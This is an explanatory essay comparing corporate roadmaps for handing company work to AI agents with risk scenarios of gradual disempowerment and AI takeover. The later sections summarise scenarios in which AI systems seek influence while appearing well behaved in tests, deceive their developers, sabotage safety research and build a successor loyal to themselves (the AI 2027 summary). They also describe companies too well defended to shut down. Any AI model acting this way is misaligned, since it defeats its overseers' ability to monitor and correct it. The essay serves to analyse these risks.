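# Corporate roadmaps to AI-run companies compared with scenarios of gradual disempowerment and AI takeover

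## Two kinds of writing about companies that hand work to AI

Companies have begun to pass work and decisions from their employees to artificial intelligence (AI), and two bodies of writing describe where this leads. Software vendors, consultancies and AI laboratories publish plans for the change, while researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI publish stories and arguments about how it could go wrong. The two sometimes describe similar arrangements. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) recommends that its customers move through three phases, and in the last, AI systems run entire business processes, with check-ins only "as needed". The AI researcher Andrew Critch published a story that ends in human extinction, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In answering readers, he described a board of directors that stops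 checking in on its automated chief executive because the meetings slow the company down.

### Terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools, whereas a chatbot only replies in text. For instance, Microsoft uses a Sales Agent that researches possible customers, emails them and sets up meetings, and a human seller then closes the deal. The agent contacted 36,000 possible customers in the first three months of 2025. An AI-run company is one in which agents carry out most processes and make most operating decisions, which Microsoft calls a Frontier Firm.

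A handover roadmap, published by a vendor, consultancy or AI laboratory, describes the stages by which work and decisions pass from people to AI. Microsoft's, for example, has three phases, beginning with a personal assistant for every employee. A risk scenario is a story or argument about how the spread of AI could lead to catastrophe. In Critch's scenario, automated companies come to trade mostly with one another, forming what he calls a production web, until they no longer need people.

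Most risk scenarios have been takeover scenarios, in which AI systems with goals of their own gain control against the wishes of the people who deployed them. In a typical one, a system behaves well while its developers test it and turns on them once they can no longer stop it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them, without any AI seizing power. In one of its examples, a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits and no longer depends on its citizens' work, so it has little incentive to give them a say. The idea has since reached a general audience through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Critch's production web falls between the two types, because nobody seizes power, yet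 by the end the companies' facilities are too well defended for anyone to shut them down.

The last term, alignment, causes the most confusion because writers apply it to both AI systems and institutions. Kulveit and colleagues use it in both cases for the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want. An AI purchasing agent that cuts costs in ways its company would approve of is well aligned with that company, but it is badly aligned if it cuts them by cancelling safety inspections. For institutions, Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Many farmers, shippers and baristas, each working mostly for their own benefit, get it to people who want it, and those people can pay because they too have work that somebody values. To that extent the economy is aligned with consumers, although nobody designed it to be.

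Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough, because the institutions that use those systems can still be misaligned. Suppose every employer in a town has an AI system that faithfully does what its owner asks, and every owner asks it to replace staff. Each system is aligned with its owner, but the town's economy serves most residents worse than before.

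### What the roadmaps are for

Vendors publish roadmaps to sell products, and consultancies publish them to sell advice. Microsoft illustrates each of its three phases with one of its own products and tells readers that "the real risk here is inaction". On the day it released its next annual report in May 2026, it also published a companion post that used the findings to present its Copilot assistant (Microsoft, 2026). A commercial motive does not make a forecast false, and vendors have information that outsiders lack. Microsoft can draw on trillions of records of how people use its office software and on its sales teams' experience with agents.

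The motive shows in the choice of comparisons. Microsoft reports that a group of nearly 700 of its sellers who used Copilot heavily brought in 9.4% more revenue per person than colleagues who used it little, and closed 20% more deals. Some of that gap may exist because energetic sellers take up new tools sooner. In the 2025 report, Microsoft says that 71% of leaders at Frontier Firms describe their company as thriving, against 39% of workers worldwide, but this compares leaders with workers in general. Microsoft also chose the Frontier Firms partly by whether they believe that agents are key to a return on AI spending, which favored optimistic firms. The 844 leaders in this group work at companies that qualified through wide use of AI and plans for more, a much lower bar than having agents run whole processes.

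A roadmap also addresses one client at a time. Microsoft warns its readers to "adapt or risk being left behind", which is sound advice for a single company whose rivals are automating. But it also expects every organization to be on the way to becoming a Frontier Firm within two to five years. If that happens, few companies will have gained a lead, and most will be automating just to keep up. Microsoft also tells clients to expect lower labour costs and, in time, higher profit margins, but the wages one client saves are money that workers would have spent at other companies.

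Microsoft mostly discusses dangers to the client. It says that with too many agents per person, people can no longer apply judgement to all of them, which leads to "business risk and potential employee burnout". It acknowledges, as background to its advice, that the change will be social as well as economic and will take decades. Its clients did not ask how the change will affect everyone else, and as a vendor it has little reason to raise the subject.

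### What the risk scenarios are for

Critch wrote instead for researchers and institutions concerned with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He chose to describe problems before solutions, reasoning that bad things can happen whether or not anyone knows how to stop them. He said he thinks the problems are tractable, but did not try to show it in that post, and he deliberately left out how regulators, customers or boards might respond well.

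Critch tells the story several times, changing who does what. In one version companies automate their managers first, and in another their engineers. The banks either automate as well or are too slow, and the companies abandon them. The ending stays the same, and Critch concludes that competitive pressure to produce causes it, whoever takes each step. ("Multipolar", in his title, refers to a world with several AI-enabled powers, none of them dominant.) Retelling the story this way is a good method for finding a cause that no single company controls. It is weaker as evidence that the ending will happen, since Critch wrote every version and could steer each of them to the same place.

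One reader, who has everyone they mentor on alignment study the post, still objected that in Critch's scenarios a large part of the economy makes the most efficient change every time. Big companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can revolt. The reader thought more work on the scenarios could deal with most of this. That may be right, but the friction greatly affects the timing, and people have many more chances to interfere with a process that takes sixty years than with one that takes six.

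Kulveit and colleagues argue more abstractly, in a chain of six claims about society as a whole. Today's institutions serve people fairly well. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought. If AI reduces that need, people lose some of their influence over institutions, which may then drift away from what people want. Where institutions already reward harmful outcomes, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one institution spread to others, as when companies use their wealth to shape policy. If enough institutions drift together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events.

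Much of the chain is conditional, and most of the dispute is about how likely the conditions are. The chain is also of little use to a single firm. It doesn't help a manager decide whether an agent should approve refunds next quarter, and the manager could reasonably reply that this decision alone would not disempower humanity.

### Forecasts and measurements

Both kinds of writing contain numbers, but neither reports a measurement of the future it describes. Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries about what they think and intend. Of the leaders among them, 81% expected agents to be at least moderately integrated into their company's AI strategy within 12 to 18 months, or by about the end of 2026. According to the US Census Bureau, 42% of American companies with 250 or more employees and 22% of all American businesses used AI of any kind in August 2026. The two sources cover different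 countries and different questions, so the Census figures do not refute the leaders' expectations, but they are probably a reason to discount them.

On the other side, Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for labour has held at around 60% of the US economy for over a century. They use the figure to show how much the economy still depends on people, but it also means that the decline they fear had not yet appeared in that statistic when they wrote. If they are right, the share should eventually fall, so tracking it is at least one way to find evidence for or against their argument.

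### How many large companies name the risk

If companies hand over decisions as the roadmaps propose, one might expect some to mention the danger of handing over too much. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked whether large companies do. It covers the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. The study uses 539 public documents from these companies, including an annual report from each. A language model sorted the relevant passages under 24 kinds of AI risk, and human reviewers checked every judgement about which company had acknowledged which risk. To count as acknowledging a risk, a company only had to recognise that the risk existed or was relevant.

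One of the 24 is loss of human agency. Its definition begins with people "delegating" key decisions to AI systems, which nearly describes a roadmap's final stage. Four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk and none of the 100 smaller ones did, so Saeri and colleagues estimate the share among the largest 1,000 at 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 3.1%. By comparison, 41% of the top 100 acknowledged that AI may discriminate, and 32% acknowledged no AI risk.

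All four companies belong to the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and web services. IBM wrote that autonomous agents could affect people's ability to think critically and make their own choices. Salesforce, which sells software for sales teams, warned that an AI system might send emails that no sales manager had reviewed or approved. Microsoft's Sales Agent also emails customers by itself, which Microsoft presents as a way to reach buyers its human sellers would never reach.

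The 4% is less striking than it may seem. Saeri and colleagues compared their results with the judgements of 272 experts on AI risk, who put the chance of severe or catastrophic harm from loss of human agency by 2030 at about 36% if nobody takes new precautions. Although high, that figure is in the lower half of the risks they rated. The companies' silence is more striking on competitive dynamics, the risk that AI developers or states race one another at the expense of safety. None of the top 100 companies acknowledged this risk, which the experts put at 53%, the second highest of all. The category still leaves out ordinary retailers that automate because their rivals have, which is the kind of competition that matters most in Critch's story.

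The study's limits affect the comparison with roadmaps. Saeri and colleagues left out marketing material and advice to other companies, which make up much of the writing in which a vendor might discuss handing over control. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Human coders agreed only moderately about which passages acknowledged a risk, and with four companies in the count, one or two different judgements would change the figure a good deal. A company may also see a danger and not mention it. The study supports the narrower claim that hardly any large companies mention this risk in the documents where they tell investors and the public about AI risks.

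### One path or two

It is not obvious whether roadmaps and risk scenarios describe the same path and judge it differently, or predict different things. Claims about "agency" show why. According to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), people gain agency as agents take over execution, because they have more room to direct the work and "make the calls". This seems to contradict the risk that Saeri and colleagues searched for, but Microsoft and the risk researchers could both be right if the first claim is about how many decisions people make and the second is about their share of all decisions. Suppose a manager used to make 20 decisions a day, and now oversees agents that handle 2,000, of which she settles 40 herself. She makes twice as many decisions as before, but her share has dropped from all of them to 2%.

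Progress requires separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. It is a question of fact, which someone could in principle answer, whether a board can still replace the AI system that runs its purchasing and whether it would notice in time that it should. If the board cannot, but its members, staff and customers all live comfortably, it is a question of value whether they have lost anything that matters, and a survey of companies will not settle it.

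Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one on each side of this line. In the first, people can no longer afford food and other necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. No business software vendor wants that, so a vendor who disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about it must think it will not happen. In the second, people stay wealthy, perhaps wealthier than now, while AI systems direct a growing part of the economy towards things that have nothing to do with people. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss, but a vendor could accept the same forecast and call it a success.

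## What the corporate roadmaps say will happen at each stage

Most handover roadmaps start with AI helping individual employees. They differ in how much work agents take over after that and what people still do. Five roadmaps that cover most of the range come from Microsoft, the consultancy McKinsey, the research and advisory firm Gartner, the AI laboratory OpenAI, and Replit, whose software builds applications from written requests.

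### Handing over processes

In Microsoft's first phase, employees do the work and AI helps with parts of it, such as taking notes in a sales meeting. Agents then join teams and carry out tasks that people give them, such as sorting customers' support requests. In the last phase, Microsoft expects people to set strategy and assign goals to agents, which work mostly with other agents. The agents design workflows and evaluate one another. People follow their progress on dashboards and step in only for critical decisions.

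In this phase, the agents usually decide when to check in with a person. They do so when they need guidance, so a manager may hear about a suspicious refund only if the agent recognises it as suspicious. The dashboard could help, but it shows a summary, and a person or a system has to choose what the summary includes.

When Microsoft described the phases, it had not gone this far in its own sales, although it expected its Sales Agent to eventually close deals without a human seller. It also expected many companies to be in more than one phase at a time. Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) gives reasons for keeping people in certain roles. For instance, customers may prefer a person, or society may expect a person to answer for a high-stakes financial decision. Microsoft therefore advises clients to work out a "human-agent ratio" for each kind of task, which is how many agents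 the task needs and how many people to guide them.

A year later Microsoft described the change differently. Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) sets out four patterns of work, which Microsoft first saw among software engineers:

- An author produces the work and asks AI for a sentence or a line of code.
- An editor states what is wanted, then corrects and approves the AI's first draft.
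- A director writes a specification and hands over an entire task.
- An orchestrator designs a system in which several agents work in parallel and pass exceptions to a person.

The patterns resemble the phases, but Microsoft now says that leaders should match each piece of work to a pattern rather than try to move all of it to the last one. For example, a company might let agents process its invoices while an employee edits every letter to a regulator. The advice is sensible, but it makes the forecast harder to test. In 2025 Microsoft described a Frontier Firm as a company whose agents ran entire processes. Under the 2026 description, a company that deliberately kept half its work with authors and editors could also qualify.

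McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* also sorts workflows by how independently agents work. People lead some workflows with help from agents, agents lead others while people make the critical decisions, and agents operate on their own in fully agentic ones. In a people-led workflow at a beverage company, agents gathered customers' comments and product managers decided what to make. At a homebuilder, agents took over administrative parts of selling houses, but sales staff still negotiated the contracts.

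McKinsey's example of full autonomy is a grocery retailer whose agents recommend products to shoppers, which raised revenue by 5–10%. Employees monitored the results and adjusted the system for seasons and promotions. Online shops have recommended products automatically for decades, and a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion. The case is good evidence that companies can let agents act without approval where mistakes do little harm, but weak evidence that they can do so with loans or medicines.

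McKinsey has a person decide when an agent is ready for more responsibility, a step it compares to moving from "intern" to "supervisor". It also warns that companies may quickly lose their best staff if they leave people with nothing to do but check AI output.

McKinsey's *The agentic organization* describes a more ambitious case, an imagined bank where AI agents handle a customer's home purchase. One agent suggests properties, another tailors a mortgage, others check the deal against the bank's policies, and still others complete the contract and pay out the loan. The bank's employees are mostly "above the loop", meaning they set goals and review results but do not approve individual actions. McKinsey would keep some people "in the loop", approving individual actions, where human contact matters.

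In McKinsey's experience, two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 agents that run a process such as signing up a new customer. Agents also supervise one another. Some challenge other agents' output, some enforce company policy, and some track regulations. Compliance officers write the policies and look into unusual cases instead of reading files line by line.

McKinsey acknowledges that a company can only use as many agents as its people can oversee, and that too much oversight would slow the agents to human speed. So a company that wants more agents has a reason to supervise each of them less. McKinsey calls for a balance, but doesn't say how to tell when a company has cut supervision too far.

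McKinsey sets no date for any of this. By its count, 89% of organizations still have an industrial-age structure, and only 1% work as the decentralised networks its plan calls for. McKinsey adds in its podcast episode *AI is everywhere. The agentic organization isn't—yet* that most leaders still struggle to turn AI experiments into value for the whole company.

### Handing over the whole company

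OpenAI's scale goes further but describes each level more briefly. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had defined five levels internally. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them. "Chatbots" hold conversations, and "Reasoners" solve problems as well as people do. "Agents" can take actions, and according to PYMNTS, OpenAI meant systems that act for a user for several days. "Innovators" help to invent things, presumably including better AI. The top level, "Organizations", is AI that can do the work of an organization.

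OpenAI's levels rank what AI can do and don't specify which work people would keep. An AI system might be able to do all the work of an insurance company, for example, while regulators still required a person to approve large claims. Microsoft's advice on how to arrange work, which includes keeping some of it with people, is therefore compatible with OpenAI's top level.

It is also doubtful that the levels form a ladder. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* objects that they are separate uses or outcomes of AI and do not measure progress along one scale. For instance, running a chain of car parks takes a lot of coordination and very little invention. AI might be able to run one before it could contribute much to physics, and would then reach the fifth level in one industry without passing the fourth.

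OpenAI called the scale a work in progress. *Artificial General Intelligence*, by enlightenedspectator, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still referred to "our five levels" in an interview published in January 2025. There is no clear sign that OpenAI has used the levels since, so they are best treated as a record of the company's thinking at the time.

Replit's roadmap is the most recent of the five and has the boldest date. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, predicted in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company* (2026) that every Fortune 500 company (the 500 largest US companies by revenue) will be "self-driving" by the end of 2030. In his account, people in such a company define the goals, exercise judgement and taste, and remain accountable. Agents do the work within boundaries that specify when they may act and when they must ask.

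The stages come from Replit's own history, which Masad described in an earlier post. The AI Daily Brief's *The Self-Driving Company* (2026) reads that post out in full. Replit started with its engineers. In January 2026 it set up a system that let any engineer direct many agents at once, and gave the agents access to the company's code, messages and documents. Staff in other departments saw engineers assigning tasks to the agents in the company's chat and began to do the same. Sales staff used agents to research customers, and support staff used them to investigate complaints.

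By late June the same group of engineers was producing 2.9 times as much code as in early January. Masad reports that the number of faulty changes and incidents stayed flat, which is impressive if so much more code went out. An agent now assesses the risk of each change and decides whether it needs a second human reviewer, which has saved 30% of the time people spent on reviews. The amount of code is a poor measure of what customers gain, and Masad told Platformer in *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself* that more code is not always better. He also reported a sharp rise in completed projects, which is probably the more useful figure.

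Masad says that Replit is already a self-driving company, which makes the prediction for 2030 less radical than it sounds. Replit doubled its engineering team while output per engineer rose, and its staff spend much of their time debating at whiteboards. A large company could presumably meet the same standard while still employing many thousands of people. The prediction is still bold because it covers every company on the list, including oil refiners and supermarket chains, but is based on the experience of a software company. Agents can check code unusually easily, since a program either passes its tests or fails them.

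Three weeks after Masad's prediction, Replit (2026) launched Missions, a product that shows how little "defining the goals" can involve. A company might enter the goal of winning its first ten paying business customers, with a budget and some boundaries. The agents then choose which industries to target, which buyers to approach and which of their problems to solve. Many companies would call those choices strategy and expect their executives to spend months on them.

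The customer still has to define success. Missions prompts them to specify, for example, whether a paid trial counts or only a signed annual contract. In Replit's trial of the product, staff requested a system to monitor the company's software, and agents built and tested one in two days on a budget of $3,000. A goal like that is fairly safe to hand over, because engineers can check whether the system works. It is harder to check whether the agents chose the right industry, because nobody sees how the company would have done in another one.

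If agents can do all of this, a company may need hardly any employees. In 2024 Altman said that he and other technology executives were betting on when the first one-person company worth a billion dollars would appear. The nearest case so far is probably Medvi, a telehealth company with a tiny staff, which drew attention in 2026 for its sales. A one-person company would meet the roadmaps' condition that people set direction, because its owner would set it. But it would still depend on many people it didn't employ, who run data centres, deliver parcels and process payments.

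### Customers that are machines

The other four roadmaps are mainly about who does the work inside a company. Gartner also expects a change in who buys from it. Gartner's *Autonomous Business Is Coming, Powered by AI* has five components instead of stages:

- operations that run and repair themselves
- employees who move from being "doers" to being "guides" of the machines
- products that adapt after the customer has bought them
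- machine customers
- a "programmable economy", in which software carries out contracts and payments automatically

A machine customer is a device or an agent that makes purchases itself, such as an appliance that orders its own supplies. Two Gartner analysts described three stages of machine customer, according to Tech Newsday's *Machine customers offer huge growth opportunity for businesses, Gartner* (2023). The first is "tethered" customers, such as printers on HP's ink subscription. Gartner now also considers more independent buyers, including systems that negotiate contracts. It thinks machine customers could drive or influence $18 trillion of purchases by 2030. "Influence" is a broad word, and might cover a person who asks a chatbot which washing machine to buy.

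Gartner (2025) reported that 29% of chief executives had a strategy for machine customers, and predicted that 50% would have one by 2027. If one company's agent orders office paper from another company's agent, no person takes part in the sale. Such sales would matter more for the economy as a whole than for either company.

Gartner's descriptions vary on how much control people keep. In *Intelligent Applications Pave the Way for Autonomous Business*, the Gartner analyst Travis writes that software agents will run most of an autonomous business and partly govern it, whereas the Microsoft, McKinsey and Replit roadmaps reserve governing for people. Gartner (2026), in advice to supply chain managers, instead defines autonomous business as a strategy that increases the autonomy of both people and machines. It adds that this is not a technology to "set and forget", because physical operations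 vary and a disruption in one place can quickly spread.

Gartner's account of jobs is also mixed. It says machines will do the drudgery while people take on bigger challenges, so machines taking jobs is not the issue. But at its 2025 conference in Barcelona, it reported that 56% of chief executives said they would use AI to cut layers of middle management within five years. Some of those managers may become guides, but a company that removes a layer usually intends to employ fewer managers.

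### What executives expect

Gartner also asked executives how much they expect their own companies to automate. Between March and November 2025, it surveyed 469 chief executives and other senior business leaders worldwide. Gartner (2026) reported that 54% of the chief executives said their companies had automated only specific tasks, and 13% expected still to be at that point by the end of 2028. Another 32% expected to use AI that learns and adapts to help people make decisions, and 27% expected their organizations to operate mainly without human intervention. Mousicos (2026), in *27% of CEOs Expect to Operate Without Human Intervention by 2028*, gives 2028 as the date for that last expectation too.

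In the same survey, eight in ten executives expected autonomous business to become the dominant form of business by 2030. That is far more than the 27%, partly because the prediction is for two years later and concerns business in general. The terms also differ, since under Gartner's less demanding definition, a company could become an autonomous business while its people still made many of the decisions.

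These figures are evidence of what executives plan, or at least of what they tell a firm that advises companies on technology. Plans can have effects well before the technology arrives. A chief executive who expects AI agents to run customer service in 2028 may stop replacing service staff who leave in 2026.

The figures are much weaker evidence of what will happen. Chief executives know their own budgets, but they don't know how reliable agents will be in 2028 or what regulators and customers will accept. Gartner reported in November 2025 that 71% of chief executives considered their company's operating model inadequate for AI, so at least some expect a change their companies are not ready for. "Without human intervention" could mean that nobody approves individual orders, or that hardly anyone works at the company. An executive at an online payments company and one at a hospital chain might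 give the same answer while picturing very different workplaces.

The survey answers may be too cautious because Gartner finished collecting them before agents improved. Masad says that around the end of 2025, agents became able to work for much longer and began to succeed at tasks they had repeatedly failed. The 54% who had automated only specific tasks were reporting something they could observe. A new survey could show how far that share has fallen, which would be better evidence of the pace of the handover than more predictions.

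### How far each roadmap goes

The roadmaps end at different points, and none of them follows a company for long after it has made the change.

| Roadmap | Furthest stage | What people keep | Date | Where the account stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Agents run whole processes, though since 2026 only where leaders choose this | Strategy, standards and critical decisions | Every organization on the way within two to five years of 2025; no date in the 2026 version | Growth and higher profit margins for the firm |
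| McKinsey | Agents run processes from end to end and check one another | Goals, policies, unusual cases and final accountability | None | An early lead over slower rivals |
| Gartner | Operations run themselves, and some customers are machines | Guiding the systems and keeping decisions in line with company values | Around 2030 | Companies that trade and pay automatically |
| OpenAI | AI can do the work of an organization | No mention | None | The ability itself |
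| Masad (Replit) | Agents do the work in every department | Goals, judgement, taste and accountability | End of 2030 for the Fortune 500 | The point at which all large US companies have changed |

Microsoft's 2026 version and OpenAI's scale differ the most. Microsoft advises choosing a pattern for each task, so a company could follow its advice for decades and still have people doing much of the work. OpenAI's top level doesn't mix human and AI work in this way, because the AI can do all of the company's work. Replit's roadmap falls between the two, with agents in every department and people still deciding the company's purpose.

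### What all five take for granted

Microsoft, McKinsey, Gartner and Replit all assume that people will still choose the goals, be able to see what agents are doing, and receive the gains. OpenAI's list is too short to cover any of this, but it treats AI that can do an organization's work as the highest level of progress, which makes most sense if people still direct that work and benefit from it. None of the five companies argues for these assumptions, and some details in the roadmaps cast doubt on them.

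A broad goal can leave major decisions to the agents. A bakery owner who tells agents to "open in the best new town" has set a goal but left them the most important decision, which is where to open. The AI Daily Brief suggests that the most powerful self-driving companies will give their agents a constant supply of customer data, so that goals change in real time and people no longer have to set them in advance. A person could still overrule a new goal, but only if someone noticed the change.

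Noticing depends on being able to see what agents do. McKinsey says companies can log and explain every action in real time, including how an agent used private data and how much it spent. But Andreessen (2026), a venture capitalist and investor in Replit, quotes Masad in *Let Chaos Reign, and Then Rein In Chaos* as saying that most agents currently run in chat windows, personal accounts and one-off scripts, and that "nobody can see what they did". Replit sells a remedy for this, so Masad has a reason to stress the problem, but he is also describing his own industry. Better records would help, though a person supervising 50 agents will have time to read only a small part of those records.

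The roadmaps mostly describe gains for the company and the employees who stay. Microsoft promises higher margins, and Masad says that Replit's staff feel "promoted". He also told Platformer he was certain that companies will get smaller and lay people off, although he expects so many new companies that there will be more jobs overall. He called it cruel to tell workers in their fifties to retrain, and said that helping them is the government's job but that the government isn't thinking about the problem.

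## What the risk scenarios say will happen, matched to the same stages

The roadmaps end with companies that have automated and are doing well. Four of the best-known risk scenarios start with similar software doing similar jobs, but continue until people have lost control. The main cause differs in each. In Critch's production web, companies compete until no person can keep up. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts much of the blame on goals that are easy to measure. Kulveit and colleagues start from the falling value of human work. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine an AI system that deceives the laboratory that built it.

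### Companies that trade with one another

Critch's scenario begins with a program that studies a company's accounts, messages and working relationships and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle quarrels without them, so they let it. Companies that keep making decisions without the software fall behind, which pushes almost every industry to adopt it.

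Next, mostly automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities come to trade with one another, because they negotiate faster than other companies and would rather not wait for them. Factories whose robots can make almost anything join them, and eventually the group needs nothing from companies outside it. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

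By now people are getting plenty of cheap goods, which makes the companies hard to oppose. Competition law is little help, since courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm. The companies have also stopped using banks, which were too slow, and pay one another in digital currencies that leave few records for auditors. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Loosely speaking, each company aims to produce as much as possible, but its real goals are whatever its software picked up in training. Once the companies no longer need to please anyone, they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people cannot survive.

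The last steps are the least convincing. Critch explains why companies automate and why auditors fall behind, but he says only that the companies' facilities have become "well-defended". He doesn't explain who let a construction company build defences that an army could not overcome.

The version in which banks automate better explains why governments might not shut the companies down. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and grow rich. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. When some people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them to survive. A government in that position might back down even if it had the stronger army.

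### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch retells the story with the same ending to show which parts of it matter. In the engineering version, companies first adopt software that writes code. Some use it to build programs that negotiate, and software that decides what to build comes later.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter who or what carries out its steps. An "agent" here is anyone or anything that acts, such as a person, a bank or an AI system.

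Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead and choose the route without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade that friend to leave it.

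In the production web, competition keeps the process going. A company that slows down to keep its managers loses orders to companies that don't, and the economy automates anyway. Critch concludes that repairing or shutting down one AI system or one company may not be enough, because another can take over its part. He would also reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says someone still has to work out what is tolerable in each industry. He doesn't consider all such processes harmful. For instance, he supports a proposal for a market in which organizations compete to regulate AI well.

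A short conversation could change the walkers' plan, but rival companies might all prefer a slower pace and still not trust one another to keep to it. Some companies face much less competitive pressure. A water company with no local rival could keep its human managers for decades, but Critch's stories include few companies like that.

Critch also varies the speed. In his fastest version, negotiating programs reach deals with almost every major company within five months, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. People hardly object, because the programs give away houses and choose news articles that present the new economy favorably. This version is harder to believe than the others, but he includes it to illustrate that the same pressure could operate at very different speeds.

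### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano's argument starts with machine learning's reliance on trial and error, which requires a result that someone can measure fairly soon. A political campaign can test many messages to find out which ones persuade a voter to choose its candidate, but it can't test in the same way whether electing that candidate would help create the kind of society the voter wants. AI therefore improves people's ability to reach measurable goals much more than their ability to reach goals that are hard to measure.

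Companies and governments adopt AI to pursue measurable goals, such as profit or a low rate of reported crime. Life improves for a while, but later the numbers stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. A police force might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and a company might raise its profit by manipulating its customers.

People notice some of this and correct the measures. As the systems grow more complex, people can no longer work out the corrections, so they hand that job to AI too, which also optimizes for something measurable. A country that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks most people may never agree that things have gone wrong, partly because many of them will be getting richer.

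Christiano's story does not describe AI killing everyone. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) points out that the story is therefore an existential catastrophe only if people cannot later change course, and that Christiano's post leaves unclear why they couldn't. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano said that people would have no alternative to the AI systems and that the systems would be powerful enough to stop people from changing course.

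The second part of *What failure looks like* is a takeover scenario. Training tries out many variants of an AI system and keeps those that perform well. A variant that mainly seeks influence would also perform well, since good performance is how a system gets more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such a variant and could even favour systems that are best at appearing well behaved.

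Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, and few of them match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain from pretending to. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear unless developers work to prevent it.

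These systems do useful work at first. A few fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but people deal with each case. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many systems to fail at once, when people depend on them too much to recover. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order that is not carried out, and a second order may fail too.

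### An economy that needs people less

Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures rather than a story with characters and dates. One pressure is competition, which works much as it does in the production web. As AI gets better at choosing investments and suppliers, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

Companies can also copy AI systems. Training a surgeon or an engineer takes years, but a company can run a second copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must by law pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but they have few equivalent costs for software.

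Expectations about AI add to the pressure to adopt it, even before the technology is ready. A student who expects AI to do most translation in ten years has less reason to become a translator, and a company that expects the same has less reason to train one. If many students and companies act on this expectation, good translators will be scarce by then, which will give companies one more reason to use AI.

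As these pressures build, labour's share of the economy falls towards zero. People may still get an income from shares they own or from government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay wealthy but lose influence. If suppliers of food and housing turn to more profitable customers, people may no longer be able to afford necessities, which is absolute disempowerment. Some things could still be cheap, so a family might have endless entertainment made by AI but be unable to afford to heat its home.

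The move from relative to absolute disempowerment needs more explanation than the other steps, because if people own the AI businesses, they should receive the profits and be able to outbid anyone for food. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems may effectively own themselves, and that markets may become too fast and complex for people to meaningfully take part. Both are possible, but neither follows just from companies replacing their workers.

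Kulveit and colleagues also include a simplified model of wages. As AI takes over tasks, wages first rise, then collapse before AI can do every task. They can rise at first because all other work depends on the jobs that only people can do. This makes the argument harder to test, since ten years of rising pay would be consistent with both the argument and a corporate roadmap.

### One laboratory's research

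*AI 2027* follows a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain. In 2025, agents go on sale as personal assistants. At first, most people refuse to let them buy anything without asking, but small automatic purchases become normal over the next few years as the agents prove reliable. Other agents write code, following instructions that programmers send through their company's chat software.

OpenBrain uses its best agents to speed up its research because it wants to stay ahead of China and its American rivals. By early 2026 the agents make its research on algorithms 50% faster. By January 2027 every researcher manages a team of AI systems, and by June most of the staff can no longer contribute usefully. Some don't realize this and slow their AI teams down by supervising them too closely.

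In September 2027 OpenBrain has an AI system called Agent-4 that does AI research better than any human. It runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking at roughly 50 times human speed. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. It also rewarded honesty, but OpenBrain could check the answers in only a few areas, and elsewhere the training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore ends up caring about success and treating honesty as a nuisance. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a chief executive who obeys regulations only when he must.

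An older AI system notices signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 is so useful that officials keep giving it more freedom.

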